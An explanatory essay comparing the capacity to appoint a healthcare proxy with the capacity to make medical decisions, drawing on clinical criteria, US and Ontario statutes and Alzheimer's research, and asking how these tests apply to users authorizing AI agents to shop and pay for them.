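# Capacity to Appoint a Proxy and Capacity to Decide, Applied to Authorizing AI Agents

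## Deciding for yourself and choosing who decides for you

An adult who cannot make a particular medical decision may still be able to choose the person who will make it. Clinicians and lawyers treat these as separate abilities. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises. Capacity to appoint is the ability to make a valid choice of proxy, a human who will decide on one's behalf. The distinction comes from medicine and the law on powers of attorney, and a version of it now arises for people who let software shop, book or pay for them.

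*Evaluation of the Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy* (Moye, Sabatino and Weintraub Brendel, 2013) describes a patient who may be able to appoint a proxy even though she cannot make her own treatment decision. Ms. A is 80 and confused after a fall. Her clinicians find that she cannot consent to hip surgery, but she consistently asks them to consult her daughter.

Ms. A apparently cannot decide about the surgery, at least for now, but that does not establish whether she can appoint her daughter to decide about it. To decide about the surgery herself, she would need to understand the facts about her hip, the risks of the operation and what life would be like without it. Choosing her daughter requires her to understand facts about her daughter and what it means to let her daughter make the decision. A confused patient might lose track of the medical facts and still understand the others.

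### One decision at a time

Older practice left little room to ask whether a person could choose who decides for them. Appel (2024) recounts in *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* that until the 1970s, disputes about capacity went to the courts, which generally declared a person "incompetent" for all purposes or not at all. A person declared incompetent often got a guardian with authority over every choice. Physicians now make most of these judgments, one decision at a time. A finding that Ms. A cannot consent to surgery therefore leaves open whether she can refuse a blood test or name her daughter as proxy. Appel prefers to reserve "competence" for court rulings and "capacity" for clinicians' findings. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, uses the terms interchangeably because neither doctors nor lawyers consistently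 distinguish them.

A patient is presumed to have capacity until someone has good reason to think otherwise. Appelbaum traces this presumption to a democratic assumption that the vast majority of people can make their own decisions, and concludes that only patients at the very bottom of the range of performance should lose the right to do so. In ordinary care, the physician talks with the patient and, without a reason for doubt, accepts the answer and does not test capacity. A diagnosis alone is not enough to rebut the presumption, since many people with mild-to-moderate dementia can still make treatment decisions.

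A drawback of presuming capacity is that it covers many people who would fail an examination. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients with acute conditions, as many as 48% of whom could not validly consent to treatment. Their treatment teams had noticed only about a quarter of those cases. The examinations are not especially reliable either. When five physicians rated videotaped assessments, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Giving physicians specific legal criteria raised the figure to 0.46, which still leaves a lot of disagreement, so another examiner might have reached a different view of a patient like Ms. A.

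### The four abilities, on a hip operation

Physicians usually apply criteria from a 1988 article by Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. Appel describes their model as the most common one in American hospitals. It requires four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. A serious deficiency in any one may be enough for a finding of incapacity.

Understanding means grasping what the doctor has explained. A patient facing hip surgery would have to say in her own words what is wrong with the hip, what the surgeon proposes to do, and what might go well or badly with or without the operation. If she forgets the explanation a minute after hearing it, she cannot do this, even if she otherwise sounds sensible.

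Appreciation, the ability to see that the information applies to oneself, is easier to miss. Appel imagines a patient who agrees that antibiotics cure bacterial pneumonia but believes a magical forcefield protects him, so he doesn't need them. On the hip ward, the equivalent would be a patient who can recite the dangers of leaving a broken hip untreated but says that hers is fine and she will walk home this afternoon.

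To test reasoning, a physician might ask what makes the operation better or worse than managing without it. The patient has to compare the options and base her choice on that comparison, but she does not have to agree with the physician. Someone who refuses surgery because she fears the anaesthetic more than having to use a wheelchair has reasoned about it. Appelbaum is explicit that this criterion concerns the process and not the outcome, since patients have a right to make choices that others find unreasonable.

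Finally, the patient has to express a choice, in words or otherwise, and keep to it long enough for the team to act on it. She may change her mind for a reason. But if she agrees to the operation at nine, refuses it at ten and agrees again at eleven, and nothing new explains the changes, the surgeon has no stable choice to follow.

Ms. A's consistency bears on this last ability. Her preference about whom the doctors should consult is stable, but that does not show that she understands what handing over the decision would involve. Some critics of the four-ability model would probably give her more credit. Appel reports their objection that the model favors people who can explain themselves, even though people can know what they want without being able to say why. One of these critics, Eilionóir Flynn, cites psychological evidence that people often come up with reasons only when asked. The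 objection seems fair in Ms. A's case, since she may be surer of her daughter than she can explain.

How much ability a patient needs also depends on the stakes. Most clinicians use some form of "sliding scale", requiring more ability when the likely harm from a choice is graver. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept the odd-sounding result that a patient may be able to consent to a low-risk, life-saving operation but not to refuse it. Mark Wicclair has replied that high stakes are a reason to check a patient's capacity more carefully, but not to demand more of it.

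*Decision Making Capacity*, a short guide for clinicians from the Palliative Care Network of Wisconsin, applies the scale to two decisions much like Ms. A's. A patient with mild dementia may be able to name a proxy, which the guide treats as simpler and less risky, but not to decide about chemotherapy for metastatic lung cancer. This fits the common view that appointing a proxy takes less capacity than making the treatment decision. However, *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy* finds agreement that the two standards should differ, but much less agreement on what the standard for appointing should be.

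### Who decides when the patient cannot

Clinicians who find that a patient lacks capacity should try to restore it before turning to someone else for the decision, according to Merck Manuals' *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, because people who lack it through delirium, intoxication or severe depression may regain it when the condition lifts. Appelbaum advises examining the patient at least twice, at different times, where the medical situation allows. He also suggests bringing in someone the patient trusts when fear or anxiety is interfering. With her daughter in the room, then, the mother might be able to make the decision herself, without appointing her daughter to make it. Many US states also recognize formal agreements for supported decision-making, in which a person chooses people to help with a decision but still makes it herself.

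If none of this works in time, somebody else has to decide. The candidates differ in where their authority comes from.

A patient gives a proxy authority, usually by signing a power of attorney for health care. An enduring (or "durable") power of attorney remains valid after she loses capacity. Under Texas law, according to *Capacity Determination and Advance Care Planning*, the document takes effect only once a physician has recorded that she lacks capacity. A patient can also give a health-care instruction, such as a living will, stating what treatment she wants or refuses. The instruction is meant to settle the decision in advance, whereas a proxy can decide once the circumstances are known. If the proxy's decision conflicts with the patient's instructions, the outcome depends largely on the document's wording, but Pope writes in *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making* that the proxy normally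 has broad discretion and that the instructions serve as guidance.

When a patient has appointed nobody, a default surrogate gets authority from the law. This is probably common, since fewer than a third of patients have completed any advance care planning documents. Most US states list by law who can serve, and Pope gives the typical order as spouse or domestic partner, adult child, parent, sibling, and then perhaps other relatives or a close friend. In states without such a law, health professionals still normally turn to close family, but with more legal uncertainty.

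A judge gives a guardian authority and sets its limits in a court order. Hospital patients with no family or close friends are far more likely to have a guardian appointed, according to Merck Manuals' *Default Surrogate Decision Making*.

Ms. A's daughter might well decide under either of the first two arrangements. If Ms. A has no husband and no other children, the usual list would make her daughter the decision-maker anyway. But a husband would come before the daughter, and another child would have equal standing with her, which would leave the doctors looking for a consensus. By appointing her daughter, Ms. A would settle the matter herself. According to Pope, whoever decides must follow the patient's expressed wishes and act in her best interests, taking into account her values as far as they are known.

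### What a user hands to an AI agent

An AI agent is software, running on an AI model, that takes actions for a user without the user approving each step. It may buy, book, pay or negotiate. The user is the principal, the person for whom someone or something else acts. Ms. A would be the principal if she appointed her daughter. The provider is the company that supplies the software and can change it. Many statutes also call a human proxy an "agent", which can cause confusion. Whether the law treats the software as that kind of agent is a separate question.

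OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent gives a consumer example. The user describes a task and the software begins to carry it out, pausing for clarification or confirmation when needed. The user can guide or interrupt it partway through. On ease of use, OpenAI adds that agent mode requires no technical skills. A user who starts a task this way faces nothing like the physician's questions in the hospital, so the user's capacity is presumed without being assessed.

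A person authorizes an AI agent when they let it act for them. Authorization includes the access they give it and the limits they set. It is easiest to see where money is involved. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users would be able to connect their Visa cards and have AI agents shop for them. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI enables the agents to browse, evaluate options and make purchases, while Visa authorizes payments and watches for fraud. Visa also outlined spending limits. The user gives the agent access to an account, accepts or sets some limits on its scope (which matters it may act on and how high the stakes may be), and decides how often it must get approval.

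The last of these may change as people get used to the product. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Visa expects users to approve most purchases individually at first. But the Visa executive Jack Forestell imagined an agent asking a user who has done this a thousand times, "Do you want me to just not check?" Until then, the agent has searched and the user has made each decision to buy. A user who says yes gives the agent standing permission to select and pay, and may learn of a purchase only once it is complete.

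It is hard to say how many people have gone that far. Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, cites a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend, but some of them may have wanted only gift ideas. But an AI agent can now fill a grocery cart and check out if the retailer allows it, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* (November 2026) describes a British first in which an agent paid for the pizzas directly from a bank account.

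Businesses can delegate even more loosely. In Mastercard's example, from the same Associated Press report, a coffee shop owner who wants an advertising campaign authorizes an AI agent to choose and buy the necessary services from web and advertising providers.

Neither the clinical writers nor the payment companies compare authorizing an AI agent with appointing a proxy, so the comparison needs to be justified. In one respect the two are alike, since the coffee-shop owner, like Ms. A, wants to choose who will act and leave the particulars to them. But Ms. A has known her daughter all her daughter's life, while the owner may have first used the software last week. Connecting a bank account to an AI agent also has its own risks, benefits and alternatives, which a person may or may not understand, just as a patient may or may not understand those of an operation. Is authorizing an AI agent more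 like Ms. A's choice of her daughter, or more like a decision about the surgery?

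## What a person must understand to appoint a proxy

How much Ms. A must understand to appoint her daughter as her proxy depends on where she lives. Appel reports in *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy* that only a minority of US states address the question in their statutes. He found no jurisdiction that uses the same standard for appointing a proxy as for making medical decisions, and those that address the matter all suggest a lower standard for the appointment. In New York, Ms. A could probably appoint her daughter without anyone testing what she understands. But Connecticut's statute, read literally, would require her to understand nearly as much as she would need to decide about surgery.

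### Presumed competence and "sound mind"

New York has the least demanding rule. The current statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Appointment of health care agent; health care proxy*, presumes every adult competent to appoint a proxy unless a court has ruled otherwise or has appointed a guardian of the person. It does not specify what a competent adult must know about the proxy or the proxy's powers.

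A doctor's finding that Ms. A cannot consent to surgery would therefore not prevent her from appointing her daughter. Appel thinks that even a psychiatrist's finding would probably not be enough to stop the appointment without a court ruling. New York gives less protection to her right to make the medical decision itself. Justia's *Determination of Incapacity* (2018), a copy of the relevant state law as it stood that year, also presumes capacity, but it has the attending physician or nurse practitioner make the initial determination that a patient lacks it.

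Appel is unsure whether a New York court would uphold an appointment by someone who clearly lacked capacity. In a case on FindLaw, a trial court upheld a proxy that Rose S. had signed in June 1999, but an appeal court declared it invalid. The appeal court cited the same presumption of competence, so the presumption evidently does not guarantee that an appointment will survive a challenge.

The New York Center for Elder Law and Justice has described the requirement more informally, writing that a person with dementia needs only a "moment of clarity" (quoted in *Capacity to Name a Health Care Proxy*, a 2020 paper by Thomas Coleman, legal director of the Spectrum Institute). This is useful advice about when to ask, but it doesn't specify what the person must understand.

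Several other states borrow their test from contract law. Michigan requires a person appointing a proxy to be of sound mind, to act voluntarily, and to be free of duress, fraud and undue influence. Massachusetts has similar wording. In California, anyone who has the capacity to make a contract may sign a power of attorney, and Tennessee's courts have adopted a contract standard. Appel notes that state statutes generally do not define "sound mind", which leaves the definition to the courts.

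That makes these states hard to rank against the others. One judge might find Ms. A of sound mind because she knows whom she wants and keeps asking for her. Another might disagree because of her confusion since the fall. The Michigan and Massachusetts statutes do cover pressure from other people, which a pure test of understanding does not. If a relative threatened to stop visiting unless Ms. A signed, she might understand the document fully and still not have chosen freely.

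Some states use a fuller version of the contract test, which requires the person to understand the agreement's nature, effect and subject matter. Connecticut requires the person to be able to understand "the nature and consequences of health care decisions". Taken literally, this wording covers the decisions the proxy will make rather than the appointment, which would bring the test close to the one for making those decisions. That seems to conflict with Appel's finding that no jurisdiction uses the same standard for appointing a proxy and for making health-care decisions. A court could perhaps reconcile the two by requiring only a general idea of what health-care decisions are, without the details of any particular treatment.

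Coleman also thinks that naming a proxy has more in common with making a contract than with consenting to treatment. But he thinks California's law gives too little guidance, and he wanted the state to adopt a specific definition like those in Vermont and Utah.

Appel describes one more approach, which is based on the law of wills and which no US jurisdiction has adopted. Under a test that goes back to two English cases, from 1790 and 1840, a person making a will has to know what a will is, how much she owns, who would naturally expect to inherit, and who will inherit under the document. Similarly, a person appointing a proxy would have to know who would decide for her if she appointed nobody. If Ms. A had a husband, she would have to know that choosing her daughter meant passing him over. This requirement seems reasonable, but it would also exclude many people who have never heard of default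 surrogates and are quite sure whom they trust.

### The three tiers of the 2023 Act

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) separates the two abilities more precisely. The Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by state governments, drafts model laws, and its Act has legal force only in states that enact it. The 1993 version, which this Act replaces, defined the capacity to make a health-care decision but had no standard for the capacity to appoint a proxy.

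Section 3 first requires a person to be willing and able to communicate a decision, using technology, supported decision-making or another reasonable accommodation if she needs it. What she must understand depends on what she is doing.

- To make or revoke a health-care decision, she must understand its nature and consequences, including its primary risks and benefits.
- To make or revoke a health-care instruction, she must understand its nature and consequences, including the primary risks and benefits of the choices it expresses.
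- To appoint a proxy, or revoke the appointment, she must recognize the identity of the person she is appointing and understand "the general nature of the relationship" between them. The same applies if she identifies someone as her default surrogate.

An instruction requires the same kind of understanding as a decision, while an appointment does not require the person to understand any risks or benefits. Suppose Ms. A wants to sign a form that names her daughter as her proxy and also refuses any future surgery. She has to understand what could happen to her without surgery in order to refuse it in advance, but to appoint her daughter she has to know who her daughter is and how they are related. The appointment could therefore be valid even if the refusal was not. The Uniform Law Commission's official comment expressly accepts that a person might lack capacity to give an instruction and still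 be able to create a power of attorney.

In the third tier, "relationship" most naturally refers to the personal relationship that already exists, such as that between mother and daughter. On that reading, Ms. A could pass without having any idea what a proxy does. The word could also refer to the legal relationship that the appointment creates, in which one person decides for the other.

The comment does not settle this, but its example suggests that the drafters were imagining someone who understands a bit more than the personal relationship. The person in the example wants their adult child to make health-care decisions and knows that the appointment would allow this, but may not understand the risks and benefits of particular treatments. The test in section 3 does not plainly require a person to know what the appointment would do.

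The signing formalities may require some of the missing understanding. The Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, Utah's version of the model law, requires an adult witness to sign the power of attorney. The witness must reasonably believe that the person is creating it voluntarily and knowingly. It is hard to see how Ms. A could knowingly create a power of attorney if she did not know that it let somebody else decide for her. But the requirement depends on the witness's belief, and most witnesses have no training in assessing capacity.

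The Act also requires about as little understanding to dismiss a proxy as to appoint one. Ms. A could revoke her daughter's appointment if she recognized her daughter and knew how they were related. She would not have to explain what was wrong with her daughter's decisions. According to the comment, amending an appointment counts as making a new one, so the third tier applies to amendments too.

Like New York's statute, the Act presumes that a person has capacity to appoint, but a physician or psychologist who has examined the person can rebut the presumption without a court. States may extend this power to physician assistants, advanced practice nurses and social workers with the right training. In an emergency, if none of these is available, another health professional responsible for the patient can make the finding. The examiner must sign a record of the cause, nature, extent and probable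 duration of the incapacity. Neither the patient's family nor the person who would decide for her can make the finding.

If Ms. A objects to a finding that she lacks capacity, she is still presumed to have it unless a second qualified professional confirms the finding or a court finds by clear and convincing evidence that she lacks capacity. This protection does not apply when she needs prompt treatment to avoid death or serious harm. Because the Act defines capacity separately for each kind of act, a finding that she cannot decide about surgery should not by itself rebut the presumption that she can appoint her daughter.

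The third tier leaves out the proxy's suitability. Ms. A has to know that the proxy is her daughter, but she does not have to know whether her daughter understands her values or would come to the hospital.

### Tests of whether the proxy is a suitable person

Vermont's test covers some of this. Under the Vermont Legislature's definition, a person can appoint a proxy if she has "a basic understanding" of what it means for someone else to make her health-care decisions and of who would be "an appropriate individual" to make them, and if she can identify the person she wants. This is stricter than the 2023 Act in two ways. It clearly requires her to understand what it means to hand over decisions, and it requires some judgment about who is fit to make them.

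The definition does not specify what makes someone an appropriate proxy. Ms. A's clinicians might accept her daughter because daughters usually are appropriate. Or they might want Ms. A to give a reason, for example that her daughter has looked after her for years. A patient who finds it hard to explain her choices would be more likely to be found able to appoint a proxy under the first approach.

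Ontario's *Substitute Decisions Act, 1992* sets a more specific test. Under section 47, a person can give a power of attorney for personal care if she can understand whether the proposed proxy has "a genuine concern" for her welfare, and appreciates that she may need the proxy to make decisions for her. Personal care includes health care, food, housing, hygiene and safety. The power of attorney can be valid even if she could not make those decisions herself when she signed it, but an instruction in the same document is valid only if she had the capacity to make the decision it concerns. Ontario therefore had different capacity tests for appointments and instructions about thirty years before the 2023 Act.

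Ontario's question suits someone like Ms. A, who has had decades to find out whether her daughter cares about her. It is also useful in cases the 2023 Act might miss, such as an elderly man with dementia who wants to appoint a new acquaintance and cannot see that the acquaintance is interested mainly in his money. He recognizes the acquaintance and can truthfully describe him as a friend he met last month, which may be enough for the 2023 Act. But he would probably fail Ontario's test, because he can no longer tell whether someone cares about him or is only pretending to.

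Concern is only part of what makes a good proxy. A daughter can love her mother and still be bad at talking to surgeons, or refuse to stop a treatment that her mother would have hated. Section 47 does not require the mother to be able to judge whether her daughter has these faults. It does test whether she can understand the proxy's motives, but people who generally understand others' motives still misjudge particular friends and relatives.

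A former Utah statute, quoted by the Spectrum Institute, covered adults who had already failed the test for making health-care decisions. To judge whether such a person could still appoint a proxy, clinicians, attorneys and courts were to consider three factors. The first was whether she had expressed an intent over time to appoint the same proxy. The second was whether the choice fitted her past relationships and behavior or, if it did not, whether there was a reasonable justification for the change. The third was whether she had expressed her choice at times and in settings where she was best able to make decisions.

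These factors are mostly evidence that the choice is the patient's own, and only indirect evidence of what she understands. Ms. A would do fairly well on them, because she keeps asking for the same person and an old woman's choice of her daughter needs little explanation. A patient who had never thought about proxies before this week and wanted to appoint a recent friend would do less well, though she could still justify her choice.

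Utah's new act appears to have replaced this test. Its capacity section has the three tiers of the 2023 Act and none of the old factors, and the Uniform Law Commission advises states that enact its model to repeal other statutes on the same subject. Appel and Coleman wrote before the change, so their accounts of Utah are probably out of date. A Utah clinician could still ask how long a patient has wanted the same proxy, but the answer would now help show whether the patient meets a much simpler standard.

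### What clinicians have proposed

The clinical proposals have tended to become less demanding over time. In 2006 the psychiatrists Scott Kim and Paul Appelbaum wrote that there was "virtually no literature on this topic", although at least one earlier paper had addressed it. *Decision-making capacity to execute a health care proxy* (2000), by Mezey and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Geriatrics Society*, concerned the development and testing of guidelines for assessing this capacity.

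Kim and Appelbaum wrote about people with impaired capacity who might take part in medical research. As Appel summarizes their criteria, the person must understand the key issues about the nature of research, after a full explanation, and apply them to herself. She must also indicate whether she would appoint a research proxy, name someone, and explain why she chose that person. In their terms, she must show appreciation, choice and reasoning. These criteria are close to the four abilities that Appelbaum and Grisso had set out for treatment decisions.

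Appel considers this a relatively high bar, probably because of the first requirement. Like Connecticut's wording, that requirement concerns the subject the proxy will decide about. A woman who trusts her husband completely and can explain why might still fail because she cannot keep in mind the difference between a research study and ordinary treatment. Even so, Kim and Appelbaum expected less of someone appointing a proxy than of someone writing advance instructions about which research to join.

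Moye, Sabatino and Weintraub Brendel, who introduced Ms. A in 2013, wrote criteria for ordinary care that require understanding and choice. The patient must understand what it means to give another person authority over her health-care decisions, through a proxy document, because she cannot consent to treatment now or may be unable to later. She must also be able to settle on an appropriate person and express that choice consistently. Ms. A does not have to understand the hip operation to appoint a proxy.

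They define an appropriate person as someone who has "a social (not professional) relationship" with the patient, knows her values, and is willing to serve, as shown by interest and concern. This definition is more informative than Vermont's "appropriate individual" and requires more than Ontario's criterion of concern, since a person can be concerned about Ms. A without knowing what she values. It also seems to exclude a home nurse or a lawyer, even when that is the only person an old man without family trusts.

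This definition is in some tension with Appelbaum's rule against judging treatment decisions by their outcome. If a patient lacks capacity to appoint because she picked the wrong sort of person, the test is judging her decision by its outcome. Moye and colleagues partly avoid this in practice. When the chosen person has a history of failing in such responsibilities, they advise clinicians to ask more questions and discuss it with the patient, rather than automatically reject her choice. They give similar advice when a patient changes her mind around the time of visits from possible proxies, which may be a sign of pressure.

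Navin, Wasserman and colleagues (2021), in *The capacity to designate a surrogate is distinct from decisional capacity*, go further and argue that choosing a proxy differs in kind from making a medical decision, rather than just being easier. A patient who cannot appreciate her condition or weigh the risks and benefits of her options may still understand what a proxy does, express a preference about who it should be, and give some kind of justification. Appel describes Navin's test as requiring only a consistent choice and a basic understanding of the role, with no separate requirement to justify the choice.

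The patient who believes that a magical forcefield protects him from pneumonia cannot decide about antibiotics, but he may know that his sister would talk to the doctors and decide for him if he appointed her, so he could pass Navin's test. Under the criteria of Moye and colleagues, he would also have to understand that the appointment is for a time when he cannot consent, and a clinician might wonder whether he can accept that he could ever be unable to consent.

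Navin and colleagues also write that many legitimate reasons for choosing a proxy would not satisfy the reasoning criterion for treatment decisions. They may be thinking of cases like a father who names his eldest son because the eldest son has always done such things in their family. The father has not compared his son with the other candidates and might be baffled by the suggestion that he should, but it would be strange to conclude that he is unable to choose. Still, "some kind of justification" is vague, so two clinicians could easily disagree about whether a particular answer counts.

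These proposals and the statutes can be only partly ranked from lax to strict, because some require different kinds of understanding. Navin's test requires a patient to know what a proxy does, which the 2023 Act does not clearly require. The Act requires her to understand her relationship with the proxy, which is not part of Navin's test as Appel summarizes it. A patient could therefore pass either test and fail the other. None of the tests requires her to predict what the proxy would decide.

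Applying these tests to software extends them beyond their proposed use. A user of an AI agent can usually name the product and knows that he is its provider's customer. That may resemble what the 2023 Act's third tier requires, but it is much less informative than knowing that someone is your daughter. The first problem is that a user could know both things and not realize that the software can spend his money without asking him.

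### Measuring the ability in people with Alzheimer's disease

Navin and colleagues write that one of the first abilities people lose in diseases like Alzheimer's is complex means-ends reasoning, or working out which option best serves one's goals. If so, there should be people who can no longer make a difficult decision but can still choose someone to make it. Kim and colleagues looked for such people in a 2011 study.

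Researchers interviewed 188 people with Alzheimer's disease about two hypothetical clinical trials, a lower-risk drug trial and a higher-risk neurosurgery trial. They used an established questionnaire to assess capacity to consent to each trial, and their own instrument to assess capacity to appoint a research proxy. Five psychiatrists then independently watched all the interviews and judged which of these capacities each person had. These counts come from MDedge's *Have the conversation early*, a report of a talk by Kim.

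| Hypothetical trial | Could consent | Could not consent | Could not consent, but could appoint a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 82 | 106 | 40 (38%) |
| Neurosurgery | 31 | 157 | 86 (55%) |

So more than a third of the people who could not consent to the drug trial could still appoint someone to decide about research for them. The proportion is higher for the neurosurgery trial because that trial was harder to consent to, so the people who could not consent to it include many who could consent to the drug trial. The higher proportion does not mean that more people could appoint a proxy for surgery.

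The 38% also means that 66 of the 106 people who could not consent to the drug trial could not appoint a proxy either, so a lower standard for appointments would not have helped them. Kim was more optimistic about people with Alzheimer's disease in general, concluding in the slides for another talk, *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity*, that it is "usually possible" to obtain a valid appointment even after diagnosis. The counts imply that between 86 and 117 of the 188 people (46% to 62%) could appoint a proxy. "Usually" is therefore fair if most of the 31 people who could consent to neurosurgery could also appoint one, which seems likely.

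Of the 157 people who could not consent to the surgery trial, 71 also could not appoint a proxy, compared with only 66 of those who could not consent to the drug trial. So at least five people could consent to the drug trial but could not appoint a proxy, which is the opposite of the expected pattern.

Missing data might explain the five cases. The slides report judgments on the drug trial for 181 people, not 188. The number who could not consent is still 106, but the number who could is 75 instead of 82. The figure of 82 may therefore include seven people with no usable judgment about the drug trial, and the five could be among them. But if those seven had no judgment about the surgery trial either, they would not be among the 157, and the five would be a real exception. Either way, five people are too few to change the main result, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone who can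 consent can also appoint a proxy.

#### How far the result depends on the judges

The psychiatrists often disagreed. All five agreed on whether 81 of the 181 people could consent to the drug trial. One psychiatrist dissented in 59 cases, and they split three to two in the other 41. Agreement between pairs of psychiatrists, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.64. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues had shown 52 psychiatrists a video of one man with Alzheimer's disease, chosen as a borderline case. Thirty-one thought he was probably or definitely capable of consenting to a drug trial, and 21 thought he was not.

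Disagreement like this could explain some of the gap between consenting and appointing. If two judgments of the same ability are both unreliable, some people will fail one and pass the other by luck. But such errors should go in both directions about equally often. In the surgery trial, 86 people failed on consent and passed on appointing a proxy. At most 31 did the opposite, because only 31 passed on consent. Luck alone is not a good explanation for a difference that large.

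A harder problem is that the study measured psychiatrists' judgments, which depend on what they thought each task required. If they believed, as most people writing on the subject do, that appointing a proxy should require less ability, they would have judged more patients capable of it. The study found that experienced clinicians judged many patients able to appoint a proxy but not to consent, though it cannot establish, independently of the clinicians' standards, that those patients had enough ability to appoint one.

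*Neuropsychological Correlates of Capacity Determinations in Alzheimer Disease* gives some idea of the standards. It uses the same kinds of interview with 77 people with Alzheimer's disease and compares the judgments of five psychiatrists with scores on a standard dementia scale. Scores for conceptualization (roughly, seeing how things are alike or belong together) and for initiating and sustaining mental activity predicted who was judged able to appoint a proxy and who was judged able to consent to the drug trial. Memory scores predicted who was judged able to consent to neurosurgery.

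The similarity between appointing a proxy and consenting to the drug trial counts slightly against the view that they require different kinds of ability. They may differ more in how much of the same ability they require. However, the scales are broad and don't measure how well a person knows her own family, so they could easily miss what is distinctive about choosing a proxy.

Conceptualization scores predicted the judgments of the more lenient psychiatrists, and memory scores predicted those of the stricter ones. The study concluded that clinicians may need clearer guidance on how much short-term memory should count.

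#### Applying the numbers to treatment

Other tests would have given different numbers. If the psychiatrists had applied the most natural reading of the 2023 Act's third tier, they would probably have found more people capable, since a person with moderate dementia can often recognize her husband and say that he is her husband. The result under Ontario's test is harder to guess, but some people who could not explain what a research proxy does might still have known well who cared about them.

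It would also be a mistake to assume that 38% of hospital patients who cannot consent to treatment can appoint a proxy. The study was about research, and Kim treats naming a research proxy as separate from signing a power of attorney for health care. Research may not benefit the patient and may expose her to risk. It is also less familiar than treatment, so people might do better when choosing someone to talk to their own doctor. But hospital patients have problems that the people in the study may not have had. Ms. A, for example, is confused after a fall and may think much less clearly on Tuesday than she did on Sunday.

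The choices were also hypothetical. Nobody in the study was about to have brain surgery, and naming a proxy in an interview does not expose a family quarrel as a real appointment can. A real choice might make people more careful or frighten them.

Some evidence suggests that people with Alzheimer's disease keep preferences much like other people's, at least about some things. Kim's slides include a small 2002 comparison of 34 people with the disease and 14 without it. In both groups, 21% were willing to take part in research involving brain surgery. The groups also gave similar answers about a brain-scan study, but only 65% of the people with Alzheimer's were willing to join a drug trial, compared with all 14 of the others. The comparison measured what people wanted, not what they understood, and with only 14 people in one group it could have missed real differences. Still, the results make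 it more plausible that a patient who has lost the details of a decision can have a settled view about who should make it.

The exact proportion is uncertain, but it matters for many people. Kim very roughly estimates that 30–40% of general hospital inpatients and 44–69% of nursing home residents lack decision-making capacity. For people with Alzheimer's disease, he and his colleagues recommend arranging a proxy in the very early stages. MDedge also reports his concern that patients with poor access to health care may be diagnosed too late to appoint one.

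For a patient who is already impaired, the disagreement about memory may matter most. Suppose Ms. A names her daughter, explaining that she has always looked after her, but forgets the conversation within an hour. When the doctor asks again, she names her daughter and gives the same reason. A strict psychiatrist might say that she cannot appoint a proxy, because she cannot remember doing so, while a more lenient one might be reassured that she gave the same answer twice without remembering the first. Section 3 of the 2023 Act requires her only to know who her daughter is and how they are related, not to remember the conversation.

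## Why choosing a proxy is held to need less than deciding

A common explanation for the lower standard is that choosing a proxy carries little risk. *Choosing a Surrogate* (2024), a clinical guide from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, notes that people generally consider it a low-risk medical decision. On the sliding scale, Ms. A might then be able to appoint her daughter for much the same reason she might be able to agree to a blood test.

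The appointment may not be low-risk, though. Ms. A's daughter may have to decide tomorrow whether the surgeons operate, and some months later whether to keep her mother on a ventilator. If the standard depends on the stakes, giving someone power over both decisions should take at least as much ability as making the more serious one. A defender of that standard could reply that most daughters decide reasonably well, so Ms. A takes only a small risk by appointing hers. But then the risk is low because of who the daughter is, and Ms. A could know that without knowing anything about hip surgery.

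### A different kind of task

Navin, Wasserman and colleagues, in *Who should get to choose their surrogates?*, reject the sliding-scale explanation. The scale adjusts how well a patient must understand, appreciate and reason about her illness and its treatment, but it always measures those same abilities. They argue that choosing a proxy is "primarily about identification, relationship, affect, and trust". A patient who understands almost nothing about her illness or treatment could still know exactly whom she relies on. Their test still requires her to know what a proxy does.

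If appointing a proxy is just an easier medical decision, anyone who can consent to surgery should be able to do it. If it is a different kind of task, some people should be able to consent but not to appoint. For example, a man with a brain injury might follow the surgeon's explanation but mistake every friendly visitor for an old friend. Kim's study of people with Alzheimer's disease found very few people, and perhaps none, who could consent but not appoint. That is slight evidence against a difference in kind, but Alzheimer's may be a poor test. Because it damages complex reasoning early, as Navin and colleagues note, most patients would lose the ability to consent before the ability to appoint on either view.

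A more serious problem is that the right choice of proxy depends partly on what the proxy will have to decide. Suppose Ms. A's daughter is devoted to her but could never bring herself to stop a treatment. She might be a good proxy for the hip operation but a bad one for the ventilator. If Ms. A cannot understand that a decision about the ventilator may arise, she cannot take this weakness into account, however well she knows her daughter.

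Navin and colleagues could reply that hardly anybody takes this into account. Healthy people often appoint a proxy years before they fall ill, without knowing which illness it will be. The reply is weaker when the decision is already known, as it is for Ms. A. Even then, her doctor could tell her that her daughter will decide whether the surgeons operate, without explaining the risks of anaesthesia.

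### Equal treatment

Comparing Ms. A with healthy people also supports a separate argument based on equal treatment. Navin and colleagues write of people in general, "We pick people we love and trust." If a healthy woman may name her daughter because she loves her, it seems unfair to demand a better reason from a woman with dementia. They conclude that patients who can appoint a proxy should have as much say about who it is as anyone with full capacity.

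Surveys suggest that this account of how people choose a proxy is broadly right. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research probes seniors' plans for end-of-life care*, 53% of people in a large 2003–04 survey had named a proxy, overwhelmingly a spouse or child. People who felt able to confide in a relative were more likely to have named someone. Iunius, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Advance Care Planning*, found that only 16.4% of 1,911 Swiss adults aged 55 and over had appointed a proxy in writing. Those who completely trusted their relatives about end-of-life matters were 7 percentage points more likely to have done so, after adjustment for differences such as age, health and family circumstances.

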